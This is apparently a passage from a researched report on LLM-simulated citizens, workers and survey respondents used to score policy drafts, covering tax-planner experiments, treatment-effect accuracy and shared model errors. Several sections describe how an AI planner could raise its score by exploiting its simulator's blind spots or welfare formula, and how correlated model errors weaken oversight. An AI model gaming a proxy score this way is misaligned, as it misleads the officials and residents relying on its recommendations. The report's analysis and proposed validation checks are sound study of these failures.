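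The simulated session lacked the real one's expert presentations, questions and moderators. The agents also knew only five facts about each person, far less than Onelink's residents, so richer profiles might do better. An adviser needs a simulator to rank drafts correctly, which it could still do if it were 18 points too low on every draft. The reading stage is more worrying for ranking, because support for resuming rose slightly on the real panel after it studied the materials but fell in five of the six models after the agents read their summaries. A simulator that gets the direction of a response wrong can rank two drafts in the wrong order, and evidence on simulated treatment effects bears on how often that happens.

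Simulated approval also depends on what the agents are asked to rate. In *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026), 3,200 GPT-5-mini agents built from Canadian survey data rated 20 policies from Canada's national AI strategy. Of the support ratings, 99.5% fell in the upper half of the scale, compared with 35.9% of the effectiveness ratings. An adviser told to maximize support would learn little from the support ratings, since nearly all of them are favorable. The paper does not treat the ratings as estimates of public opinion.

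Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to bring out arguments rather than predict opinion, because their agents did produce varied reasons for both sides. They acknowledge that they could not evaluate this use, since their benchmarks record people's opinions but not their arguments. Their suggestion is close to RAND's intended use.

### Officials who began with what they could check

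Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, worked with a university's emergency-preparedness team for over a year. The team knew of simulation models for emergencies but had not used them because its members doubted that the models captured the details of real situations. They agreed to explore using simulations without committing to act on the results.

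The project settled on simulating an evacuation of the graduation ceremony. Over five rounds of design, the simulation grew to 13,000 agents who moved through the venue and communicated with one another. Li and colleagues found that officials engaged with it seriously only when they could check the parts they cared about against reality, so the researchers recommend starting with scenarios where such checks are possible. Early, imperfect versions also prompted officials to explain unwritten details about roles and relationships. The team eventually used the simulations for volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning, but not as forecasts.

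People proposed the policies here, and they knew things about the campus that the language model could not know. The simulation therefore did not share most of their errors, and no automatic search steered the proposals toward its blind spots.

These checks are limited because a simulation that reproduces an ordinary graduation crowd can still be wrong about a frightened one, and emergencies are too rare to test it on. Li and colleagues also studied whether officials found the simulation useful, which doesn't show whether it made evacuations safer. A city planning a congestion charge could start similarly by simulating a fare rise it has already been through, but the simulation's predictions for a $60 fee would remain untested.

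### Conditions for use

The case for these tools is strongest where the alternative is no consultation. Chen and colleagues point out that officials can usually survey each respondent only once, so they cannot ask the same people about ten versions of a plan. RAND notes that participants in policy forums often have little or no part in writing the outcome, and that AI could help them revise a draft during the meeting.

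Luo and colleagues accept that simulations have great potential but want three preconditions met before anyone uses them for consequential decisions. They worry partly about misuse, since the same crowd model that helps officials plan an evacuation could help an attacker do the most damage.

The first precondition is that simulations of marginalized groups should not be treated as neutral technical findings. Discrimination partly shaped the historical records that would be used to validate these simulations, so Luo and colleagues also require validation against what the communities report. This rule would often apply to a strategy for violent crime, which is RAND's example.

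The second precondition is that the people a simulation represents help choose its scenarios and outcome measures before anyone builds it, and have a formal chance to contest the results. Onelink partly meets this condition, since its researchers worked out the questions with the local residential committee. But Luo and colleagues distinguish participants from subjects, and being interviewed does not by itself give a resident any say over the simulation.

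The third is accountability. The official record should show who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it, and the commissioning party should not control the validation. This guards against a conflict of interest but not against shared error, since the validator could run the same language model. Validation against what communities report does more to catch shared error because it uses evidence from outside the models. Luo and colleagues also warn that an imperfect result, once in the policy record, can become a baseline for calibrating later models. Those models would then share the first simulator's error.

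These conditions would take time and money, which the simulations are meant to save. It would be reasonable to waive some of them for a draft that only starts a discussion, as RAND intends. But real stakeholders cannot defend an option that the loop dropped before they saw it, and showing them a few rejected drafts as well would take almost no extra time or money.

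## Tax schedules tuned on workers run by the planner's own model

Income tax is a convenient test for a policy search because economists already have formulas for the best schedule, and the most important response, how much people work, is a number. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), one language model, Llama-3.1-8B, both set the tax rates and played the 100 workers who paid them.

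### The simulated economy

Each worker has a persona, such as a 45-year-old teacher who thinks of taxes as a civic duty, and a fixed skill level s. Karten and colleagues drew the skill levels from a curve that they fitted to US census survey data. The worker chooses weekly hours, l, between 0 and 100, and its income follows:

- pre-tax income: z = s × l
- after-tax income: ẑ = z − T(z) + R

T(z) is the tax, and R is a rebate that gives every worker an equal share of the revenue. In the simpler of two scenarios, the worker's utility is

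u = (ẑ^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − ψl^δ

The first term is the value of the money, which grows more slowly as income rises, and η sets how much more slowly. The second term is the burden of working. The planner maximizes the sum of u/z over all workers, so a given amount of utility counts ten times as much for a worker earning $20,000 as for one earning $200,000.

Llama's weights stay fixed, and all the learning happens in the prompts. At the start of each tax year the planner can move each marginal rate by up to 20 points, and the workers then have 128 steps to adjust. A worker's prompt contains its recent results and sometimes a hint, for example that cutting its hours lowered its utility, so it should work more. The planner's next prompt contains the spread of incomes and utilities, the recent welfare scores, and the best schedules so far with their scores. Early planner prompts include an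 instruction to try varied rates, and later ones include an instruction to settle on whatever scored highest. In one test the planner reached 84.9% of the simulated optimum with both instructions, 77.9% without the first and 63.0% without the second.

### What the 93% measures

In the more elaborate scenario, with the seven federal tax brackets, the planner's final schedule produced 93% more welfare than the current US schedule. Karten and colleagues then ran a grid search, which tries a set of changes to the rates and keeps the best, and found a schedule that produced 114% more. The planner's schedule reached about 90% of the welfare of the grid search's schedule (1.93 divided by 2.14).

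The grid search began from the planner's own schedule, so this "optimum" is the best schedule found nearby. A very different schedule might score higher. In a second scenario, with three brackets, Karten and colleagues used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez as the benchmark, but they estimated its inputs by varying the planner's schedule, so that benchmark also depends on the planner.

The same simulated workers scored the US schedule, the planner's schedule and the grid search's. If Llama's workers dislike current federal taxes more than real Americans do, the 93% figure is too high even if the simulation scores the new schedule perfectly. The grid search's extra 21 points could come from a better policy or from a closer fit to Llama's mistakes. The experiment can't show which, because no real person worked under any of the schedules.

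The search was also short. The planner proposes one schedule per tax year, so the number it tried can be calculated from the step counts in Karten and colleagues' tests of tax-year length. The third column below gives that number.

| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Schedules tried | Share of simulated optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
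| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

These tests examined how long workers need to adapt. The last two rows come closest to testing search strength, and in them the planner gained nothing from trying twice as many schedules. But fifty schedules is a small number for an automated search.

### Where the planner and the workers can share an error

In the simpler scenario, the language model's own tendencies have little effect on the workers' choices. The formula sets each worker's preferences, and the hints push the worker toward the hours that score highest under it. If another model played the workers, they would probably work similar hours. Any error would come mainly from the values of η, ψ and δ, which determine how strongly workers respond to taxes.

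Such an error can still change the top tax rate substantially. Saez's formula sets the top marginal rate at (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e), where G is the weight society gives to the people who pay it, a describes how the top incomes are spread, and e is the elasticity, meaning how strongly income responds to the share of each extra dollar that people keep. With illustrative values of G = 0 and a = 1.5, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a top rate of 57%, and an elasticity of 0.25 gives 73%. If real workers had the first elasticity and simulated workers the second, high earners would pay 16 cents too much tax on each extra dollar.

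The seven-bracket scenario, which produced the 93% figure, relies much more on the model. Llama also decides whether each worker is satisfied with its taxes, and a dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of utility. A language model wrote the personas from demographic statistics and set the size of the penalty so that rates one bracket out of line would halve a worker's utility. In one published example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 keeps 68 cents of the next dollar, above a target of 65, and pays about 22% overall, below a limit of 25%. Llama rates the entrepreneur as satisfied, but the persona description contains neither cutoff.

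A penalty that large could account for most of the headline result. If it halves a worker's utility, and every worker were dissatisfied under the US schedule but satisfied under the planner's, simulated welfare would rise by about 100% without anyone's income changing. Karten and colleagues do not report how much of the 93% gain comes from money and how much from satisfaction, but they plot one worker whose penalty almost disappears between the first tax year and the last.

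Real people care whether taxes seem fair, so a model that ignored this would also be wrong. But Llama's assumptions about what satisfies an entrepreneur or a retail clerk determine the score, and the planner uses the same assumptions to propose rates, so nothing prompts it to correct them if they are wrong. Mistakes about low-paid workers affect the score most, because the 1/z weighting counts the same penalty ten times as much at an income of $20,000 as at $200,000.

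Karten and colleagues list their use of a single 8-billion-parameter model as a limitation, and say that larger or smaller models could change the welfare levels. The other limitations they list are that skills never change, workers adjust within a tax year, the personas only approximate how traits go together in the real population, and they simulated only 100 workers under US brackets.

They also ran the whole simulation on two other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 97.84% of the optimum and GPT-4o reached 98.20%, a difference they attribute to better optimization. That may be right, but they changed the model for the planner and the workers together. Each planner still faced workers run by its own model, so it could also have scored well because it could easily guess their preferences.

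### What a longer search could exploit

Nobody has run this search for thousands of tax years, so the following is inference from how the simulation works.

Each worker is judged either satisfied or dissatisfied, with nothing in between. If Llama applied the entrepreneur's 65-cent target consistently, cutting the marginal rate from 36% to 35% would make a dissatisfied worker satisfied and could double its utility. With enough tries, a planner could set the seven rates just on the right side of as many such cutoffs as possible. Because its prompt always contains the best schedules so far, the next proposal would build on each lucky placement. The score would rise even though real entrepreneurs would hardly notice a one-point difference.

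Shared lineage would speed this up. A Llama planner already associates entrepreneurs with certain rates, so its early proposals would tend to land near the cutoffs that Llama workers apply. In the worked model's terms, it would propose blind-spot policies more often than chance.

Another weakness is in the welfare formula, and it would remain if a different model replaced Llama in playing the workers. Karten and colleagues weight each worker's utility by 1/z, where z is what the worker earns now, so a worker who earns less counts for more. Suppose 100 identical workers earn $60,000 each, η is 0.5, and everybody halves their hours. Each worker's utility from money falls by about 29%, but the weight doubles, so simulated welfare rises by 41%, even before counting the extra leisure. A planner could therefore raise its score by discouraging work. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the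 spread of pre-tax incomes stayed stable in the run that Karten and colleagues plotted, but a longer search might find such a policy.

### Planners with less in common with their workers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) uses neural networks, not language models, for both the planner and the workers. They learn from scratch by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn more reward. Four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses, and the planner resets the tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years. The workers practice under random taxes before the planner starts to optimize, because high taxes early on could otherwise teach them to stop working altogether.

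This search was far stronger than Llama's, using about a billion training samples. In a simple economy where theory gives the answer, it found almost the same schedule as Saez's formula. In the house-building game with four workers, its schedule beat the formula's by 8% on a welfare measure weighted toward low earners and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

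Neither the planner nor the workers were trained on text, so they could not share the views that language models absorb from it. But like the bandit that Huang and colleagues trained, the planner learned about people only from its simulation, including the simulation's errors. The workers did discover one real way to reduce their tax, which was to earn a lot in some years and little in others. They could not hide income, because the simulation did not include that action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the welfare ranking depends on the welfare measure and on people responding only through the modeled actions.

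An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), included a test on people. Groups of four paid players, recruited through an online job market, played the game under different tax systems. In simulation, the learned schedule beat Saez's formula by 16% on equality multiplied by productivity. With people, the two did about equally well on that measure, though the learned schedule was clearly better on welfare weighted toward the poorest players.

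The test with human players is weak evidence that the 16% gain disappeared, because its conditions differed from the simulation's. People played under a fixed schedule that Zheng and colleagues picked from several that had done well, and in simulation it was only competitive with Saez's formula. The players could not trade, and they earned so much less than the simulated workers that Zheng and colleagues cut the income brackets to a third of their size. Still, people often blocked one another from reaching resources, which the simulated workers had never learned to do.

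Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, put a language model back in the planner's role but kept a population trained by reinforcement learning. In one of their three games, seven harvesters pick apples that stop growing back if they pick too many, and the planner taxes heavy picking. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini settled on its taxes after about 36,000 steps, while the AI Economist's method needed about 984,000 to reach a similar result. In a second game, in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the language models were again much faster but ended with lower scores, 35.6 and 39.2 against 43.9. Gasztowtt and colleagues found that the models tended to avoid extreme incentives and often made small adjustments to earlier choices when a bigger change would have helped.

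That caution lowers the planner's score in a game whose scoring is exactly right, but it might help against a flawed simulation because it keeps the planner close to ordinary policies. The models' speed is more worrying. It came partly from prior knowledge, since they did worse when the prompt did not describe the problem. That knowledge is only a head start when the population consists of learned harvesters, but when Llama plays the workers, it comes from the same training as the workers' answers.

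*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to varying the model family. It simulated 50 households with Alibaba's Qwen-turbo and tried three planners: Qwen-turbo itself, the larger Qwen-max, and GPT-4o. All three generally outscored the federal schedule, Saez's formula and an economy without taxes over the long run, although the GPT-4o planner did slightly worse after month 100 of 120. Wang and colleagues conclude that the system is robust to the choice of model, but their results show this only for the planner's model. The households ran on Qwen-turbo every time, so if their responses to taxes were unrealistic, all three planners could have benefited from the same error.

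There is some reason to doubt those households. In the AI Economist's game, the untaxed economy always had the highest productivity, as textbook theory predicts, but in TaxAgent it had the lowest, and its unemployment exceeded 10%. The two economies work differently, and TaxAgent measures productivity by average wealth, so each result could be correct within its own simulation. But a government that wanted growth would get opposite advice from the two simulators.

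### A successor with households learned from data

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the LLM Economist by December 2026. The closest successor is *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the language-model workers with simulated households trained on US spending surveys from 2014 to 2018 and tested on data from 2020 to 2024. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek proposes tax policies, runs each through the simulated economy and picks one. When the goal was output, simulated GDP for 2025 was 8.9% higher under this planner than when the same model chose taxes without first testing them in the simulation.

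This arrangement removes most of the shared lineage, but the planner is still evaluated in the simulation it used to choose its tax schedule. A planner that can consult the simulation beforehand should win that comparison whether or not the simulation is accurate.

The gain also depends on the simulation's weakest part, its predictions of how households change their hours. Simulated GDP rose because lower income taxes led households to work 13.3% more hours. But the learned households' typical error in predicting changes in hours was 0.94 times the spread of the actual changes, and a forecast that gave every household the average change would score 1. In the test data 24.1% of people worked no hours at all, but the simulation put only 7.0% in that group, so it would have trouble modeling people who start or stop working because of a tax. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no observed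 outcomes to check their counterfactuals against.

When Mi and colleagues changed the planner's goal from GDP to social welfare, it raised income taxes. In the simulation, welfare rose by 34%, while hours worked fell by 12% and GDP by 11%.

### The missing experiment

Of these projects, only the 2020 version of the AI Economist rescored a finished schedule with workers from a different source, its paid players. It tested one learned schedule, so it could not show how the result changes with a longer search. For the LLM Economist, rescoring with other simulated workers would take fairly little computing time. Karten and colleagues report about 25 worker decisions per second with 100 workers on eight graphics processors. At that speed, rescoring one schedule over one tax year would take about nine minutes, and a search of 400 tax years would take about two and a half days.

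The experiment would save the planner's best schedule after, say, 10, 25, 100 and 400 tax years, and repeat each search several times from different random starts. It would then score every saved schedule, and the US schedule alongside it, with four kinds of workers:

- Llama workers, as in the original
- workers run by a model from another developer
- workers who follow a formula, with responses to taxes that economists have measured in real people
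- for the satisfaction verdicts, real people in the same occupations and income groups, who see the rates and say whether they find them acceptable

If the gains are real, all the scores should rise with longer search, though perhaps by different amounts. If the planner is exploiting Llama's mistakes, the Llama score should keep rising while the others level off or fall.

That alone would not show whether it matters that the planner and workers share a model, because any planner can exploit a flawed simulation. A second planner, built on another developer's model, should therefore also tune schedules on the Llama workers. If both planners' schedules lose about as much when rescored, the workers' errors explain the whole loss. If the Llama planner's schedules lose more, or start losing after fewer tax years, the shared model is making the problem worse. Each planner should also review the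 final schedules, to test whether the second planner rejects bad ones that the Llama planner approves.

A check that takes less compute is to show each planner two schedules and ask which one the workers would score higher. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) ran a similar test on other tasks, and the optimizing model could not reliably predict which option its simulator would prefer. If Llama predicted its own workers' preferences much better than an outside model could, that would be a fairly direct sign that the planner and workers share views.

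The measured responses would need to be used with care because economists estimate them from past reforms. They are most reliable near the current schedule, and a long search may end far from it. They can also mislead when people affect one another's incomes. In the AI Economist's game, a standard regression gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but Saez's formula worked best with a value of about 3, partly because high earners who faced higher taxes bought less from others.

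Workers in Karten and colleagues' simulated economy can respond to a tax only by changing their hours, whichever model runs them. Real people can also retime their income, reclassify it or move. A schedule could therefore pass every check that uses language-model workers and still raise much less money than predicted.

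## How language models misjudge people's responses, and how far they share the errors

Measuring a simulated population's errors requires interventions already tested on real people, and climate psychology has a large set of them. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a tournament in 63 countries that randomly assigned people to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, repeated the experiment with language models simulating 59,508 of the participants, from 62 countries.

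### Matching answers and estimating effects

In one intervention, people were told that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In another, they were asked to write a letter from their future self. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes, from 0 to 100. Researchers measured action with a tree-planting task, which *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* describes as optional and mentally demanding. People could plant up to eight trees by searching screens for particular combinations of numbers. Li and Ji converted the result to a scale of 0 to 100.

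Li and Ji wrote a profile of each participant that gave their age, country, education, possessions, politics and estimate of the scientific consensus. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku the profile and the text of any intervention the person had received, and asked how the person would answer.

A treatment effect is the average response with an intervention minus the average response without it. If a simulator's answers are too high by b₀ on average in the control group and by b₁ in the treated group, its error on the treatment effect is b₁ − b₀, so a bias that is the same in both groups cancels out. A simulator that is perfect on the control group and 9 points too high on the treated group overestimates the effect by 9 points. That bias would barely raise its error on individual answers, which is typically above 20 points anyway.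 To match individual answers, a simulator mostly needs to know how people differ from one another, and an intervention changes those differences very little.

Li and Ji compared the models with two simple regressions that used the same background facts. The table gives average errors in points.

| Outcome | Individual answers, regressions | Individual answers, language models | Treatment effects, regressions | Treatment effects, language models |
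|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 15.3–15.4 | 16.0–18.0 | 3.0 | 6.5–12.5 |
| Policy support | 13.9–14.1 | 15.2–17.2 | 2.9 | 3.3–6.5 |
| Action | 39.7–41.5 | 40.7–43.2 | 7.0–7.2 | 8.4–16.4 |
| All three | 23.0–23.7 | 24.3–26.1 | 4.3–4.4 | 8.7–9.4 |

The models were nearly as good as the regressions on individual answers and about half as good on treatment effects.

The regressions had an advantage, though, because Li and Ji fitted them separately to real participants in each condition, including the treated ones. A city with a new congestion charge has no treated residents to provide such data. The measured human effects are also noisy, because the experiment has only about 80 people per condition in each country, so even a perfect simulator would miss them by a few points.

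Li and Ji's main comparison leaves out the forecast that nothing changes, which would be a more useful baseline for a planner and might have done well. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, an analysis of three interventions from the tournament, found that none raised belief in climate change, one raised policy support, and the only one that affected tree planting reduced it.

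### Choosing a prompt for realism

A city that builds simulated residents will probably try several prompts and keep the one whose answers look most like a real survey. Li and Ji tested this procedure by trying five alternatives to their plain prompt on 5,093 people from the control group, which has no treatment effect to check against. They kept two of the prompts for the next stage.

The more realistic prompt added the real answers of six similar people from the same country. It gave the lowest error on individual answers with all three models, 22.8 to 25.0 points. But its error on treatment effects was higher than the plain prompt's in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Gemini's error rose from 16.4 points to 36.7 and Claude's from 8.4 to 44.2. The prompt did worse on treatment effects even though the six examples came from people in the same experimental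 condition, so that a model simulating someone who had read an intervention also saw how real readers of it had answered.

The other prompt told the model to reason through a theory in which values lead to beliefs, beliefs to a sense of obligation, and obligation to action. It barely improved the match to individual answers, so a city choosing a prompt on realism alone would have rejected it. But it lowered the effect error in eight of nine combinations and brought the overall error down to between 5.4 and 5.8 points.

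Li and Ji repeated the comparison on two smaller climate experiments, with more mixed results. In the 12-country experiment, the realistic prompt reduced the effect error from 26.5 points to 19.3, but the theory-based prompt, which was the worst of the three on individual answers, reduced it to 4.3. In the 27-country experiment, the three prompts were within 0.3 points of each other. So choosing the most realistic prompt does not always increase the effect error, but it did not give the lowest error in any of the three experiments.

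Across the 62 countries, error on individual answers was also a poor guide to error on treatment effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

### What simulated people say and do

Among the real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with tree planting, and many who believed in it skipped the tedious task. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39 with the plain prompt, 0.49 with the six examples and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt, even though Li and Ji asked about the outcomes in separate sessions.

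The simulations also overstated the link between effects on belief and effects on tree planting. Across countries, the correlation between an intervention's two effects was −0.03 in people and 0.82 in the simulation with the theory-based prompt. Noise in the country-level results would pull the human figure towards zero, so the true figure may be somewhat higher, but such noise can't explain the gap between human and simulated results at the individual level.

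Li and Ji then edited the interventions to see which parts of the text affected GPT-4o-mini's estimates. When they rewrote the scientific consensus message to blame natural cycles for the warming, the model's overestimate of its effect fell by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 for policy support, as expected for a message that now argued the opposite. The estimates for tree planting changed in no consistent direction. Telling the model that views and behaviour are distinct increased the action error for all three interventions tested. Telling it that behaviour changes less than views do reduced the error for one intervention, made no difference for another, and added 8 points for the letter from the future self.

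So an instruction in the prompt doesn't reliably remove this error. The prompt that gave the best effect estimates also produced the tightest link between belief and action. A team that properly validated its simulator on treatment effects could still end up with simulated residents who nearly always do what they say.

The implications for an adviser are an inference, because Li and Ji did not run a search against their simulated participants. Suppose a city wants fewer car trips and asks simulated residents how much they would drive under each draft policy. If simulated driving follows simulated concern about traffic, the adviser can raise its score with an information campaign, which is inexpensive and easy to vary, and it would tend to choose the campaign over an extra bus at 5 a.m. Real residents might become more concerned but drive as much as before. The adviser would tend to favor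 policies that change what people say more than what they do. An adviser that had learned the same link between belief and action would also suggest such campaigns more often, making the search more dangerous, as in the worked model.

Simulated surveys often exaggerate how consistent people's attitudes are. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Williams and colleagues in which neither persona prompts nor further training reproduced the correlations between attitudes in the World Values Survey. Even detailed interviews may not solve this. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports that the researchers behind Stanford's interview-based agents acknowledge that agents can predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes correlate across a sample.

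Simulated surveys also get groups wrong. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated Americans exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang 2026) used European survey data and found that the model had almost no ability to recover differences between individuals. A plain regional average of real survey answers estimated each country's mean better than the model did.

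### How far models share their errors

Li and Ji's three models are small and well behind the best of late 2026. A city could hope that a stronger model from another company would at least make different mistakes. Three studies have measured how much models' errors overlap, but they used exam questions, résumés and forecasts, so applying their results to policy is an extrapolation.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. The average was 60% on the Helm leaderboard, where random picks would match a third of the time, and 42% on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where they would match 13% of the time.

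In their regressions on the Helm data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13.5 points more often. On that evidence, the adviser and the simulated residents would share more errors if a city bought the two best models from rival companies than if it bought two mediocre models from the same company. In the Hugging Face data, the two differences are closer in size, at about 5 points for accuracy and 6.6 for a shared company.

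Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree a lot even if they have nothing in common, so Goel and colleagues subtract that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer, based on the probability each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and 1 is the maximum. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises as models become more capable. This supports Kim and colleagues' result with a measure that corrects for accuracy, although both studies are from 2025 and don't cover later models.

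Forecasting is closer to a policy adviser's work. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error on a question is the probability it gave minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, and they barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

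Spiro's measure of error correlation runs high by construction, because the same outcome enters both errors. Its apparent match with the worked model, whose 80:20 split between shared and private error implies a correlation of 0.8, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Two forecasters who know nothing and guess independently, with guesses that vary around 50% by a standard deviation of 20 points, would still have an error correlation of 0.86 if half the events happened, because each outcome shifts both errors in the same direction. Some of the overlap is real, though. The Metaculus crowd's average squared error on these questions was 0.084, against 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, so a good part of what the models got wrong together was probably foreseeable.

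Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a milder form of this problem. Twenty models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and their errors were measured against a human's ratings. The errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. If the human misjudged a résumé, though, every model would seem to make the same mistake.

Nobody seems to have published a measure of how far two models' errors on treatment effects coincide, which a policy adviser would need to know. Li and Ji's results hint that the overlap is incomplete. Claude's error was much larger than the other two models' on belief (12.5 points against 6.5 and 7.8) and much smaller on tree planting (8.4 against 14.5 and 16.4). Their synthetic data are online, so anyone could calculate each model's signed error for every country and intervention and correlate the errors between models. It would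 be best to compare each model with a different half of the human participants, because otherwise noise in the human results would count as shared error.

### Whether simulations rank interventions correctly

An adviser that gets effect sizes wrong can still be useful if it ranks the options correctly, and there is good evidence that language models often get the ranking roughly right. In the best-known study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The simulated and actual treatment effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, reported a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 on one large experiment about emotions and gender,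 compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the 70-experiment study, keeps the main result and shows that it also holds for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. So GPT-4 was not just remembering published findings. The predicted effects were too large throughout, by about a factor of two according to Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study. In a second set of 15 megastudies, each of which tests many interventions at once, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of experts. The megastudies look more like an adviser's problem, because some of the correlation across 70 experiments on different subjects can come from knowing which subjects people are easily swayed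 on. That knowledge doesn't help an adviser compare 100 versions of one charge.

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) compared GPT-4's predictions for the same experiments with a forecast of zero effect for every intervention. GPT-4's raw predictions reduced the squared error by only 10% relative to that forecast. Shrinking them by a factor estimated from the other experiments raised the reduction to 66%. GPT-4's predictions contained information about which interventions work better, but the predicted effects were so much too large that they were barely better than predicting zero until they were rescaled with human data.

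Shao and colleagues also audited a recent model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments in which people learned how many others support climate action. This time there was no sign of exaggeration. In the American experiment, the message raised people's intention to speak up about climate change by 0.007 standard deviations, compared with 0.028 for Sonnet's simulated respondents. But a forecast of zero would have passed the same test, so the agreement is weak evidence that Sonnet can predict a response. The message did change people's beliefs about their fellow citizens, by 0.351 standard deviations, but the change among Sonnet's respondents was 0.065, less than a fifth as much.

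Sonnet's simulated respondents did reproduce one pattern in those beliefs at nearly the correct strength: people who had most underestimated others' support changed their minds most. Shao and colleagues singled out the gap in average beliefs only after seeing the data, so that finding needs to be replicated.

Li and Ji's models overstated changes in attitude and Sonnet understated one, so the newer model's errors aren't just smaller versions of the older ones. But Sonnet may still link beliefs to behaviour too closely. Its shift in intentions was 43% of its shift in beliefs, compared with about 2% in people, or 18% at the top of the human margin of error.

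### Rankings under a search

If a simulator doubles every effect, the adviser still picks the best draft, and the harm comes later, when the city compares the promised benefit with the cost and adopts a charge that isn't worth it. Uneven errors do more damage because they change how the drafts rank. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the original main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Such a simulator would be a bad one to search, because an adviser looking for large effects would find many that people had not shown.

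A simulator whose predictions correlate highly with true effects across all drafts can still be much less accurate at ranking the best ones. Suppose simulated and true effects both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.85. Among the tenth of drafts with the highest simulated effects, the correlation is only about 0.55, and among the top hundredth it is about 0.45. The simulator is therefore much better at separating poor drafts from promising ones than at choosing between promising ones, which is the task in the late rounds of a search. The published correlations also come from interventions that researchers devised without consulting a simulator, not from drafts that an adviser has revised many times to raise their simulated effects.

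Running the simulation again is a weak check. Bastani and colleagues tried something similar in their refugee example, scoring the chosen policy with models trained on resampled versions of the same data. The false gain was as large as before with one method and smaller but still large with boosted trees. It mostly disappeared with a third method, but in other setups that method's estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

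It is reasonable to use a simulated ranking to draw up a shortlist. Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects to screen designs before a study on people, with separate screening for attitudes and behaviour. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that combining the model's forecasts with human ones beat either alone. If the best of 100 drafts has a fair chance of being in the simulator's top ten, a city can gain a lot from the simulation by piloting all ten. Adopting the top-ranked draft instead would mean relying on the least reliable part of the ranking.

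Hullman and colleagues favour statistical calibration, which uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. In its basic form, the estimate for a policy is the average simulated answer plus the average gap between real and simulated answers among people for whom the city has both. If the human sample is representative, the simulator's bias cancels out, whether or not the adviser shares it. The correction applies to the policy those people were asked about, so once the adviser revises the draft against the corrected score, the gap may change and the city has to ask people again.

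## Messages tuned to win simulated customers and voters

An adviser can raise its simulated score just by describing a policy more attractively, as with the renamed congestion charge. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that a simulated audience would choose. The products, candidates and news events stayed the same, so every gain came from the wording.

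### Two ways to learn from an audience

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrote the messages. For each of 1,024 product listings, candidate biographies or news articles, a model produced two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 personas, who read both versions, gave their thoughts and picked one. The personas, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, came from a dataset of character biographies.

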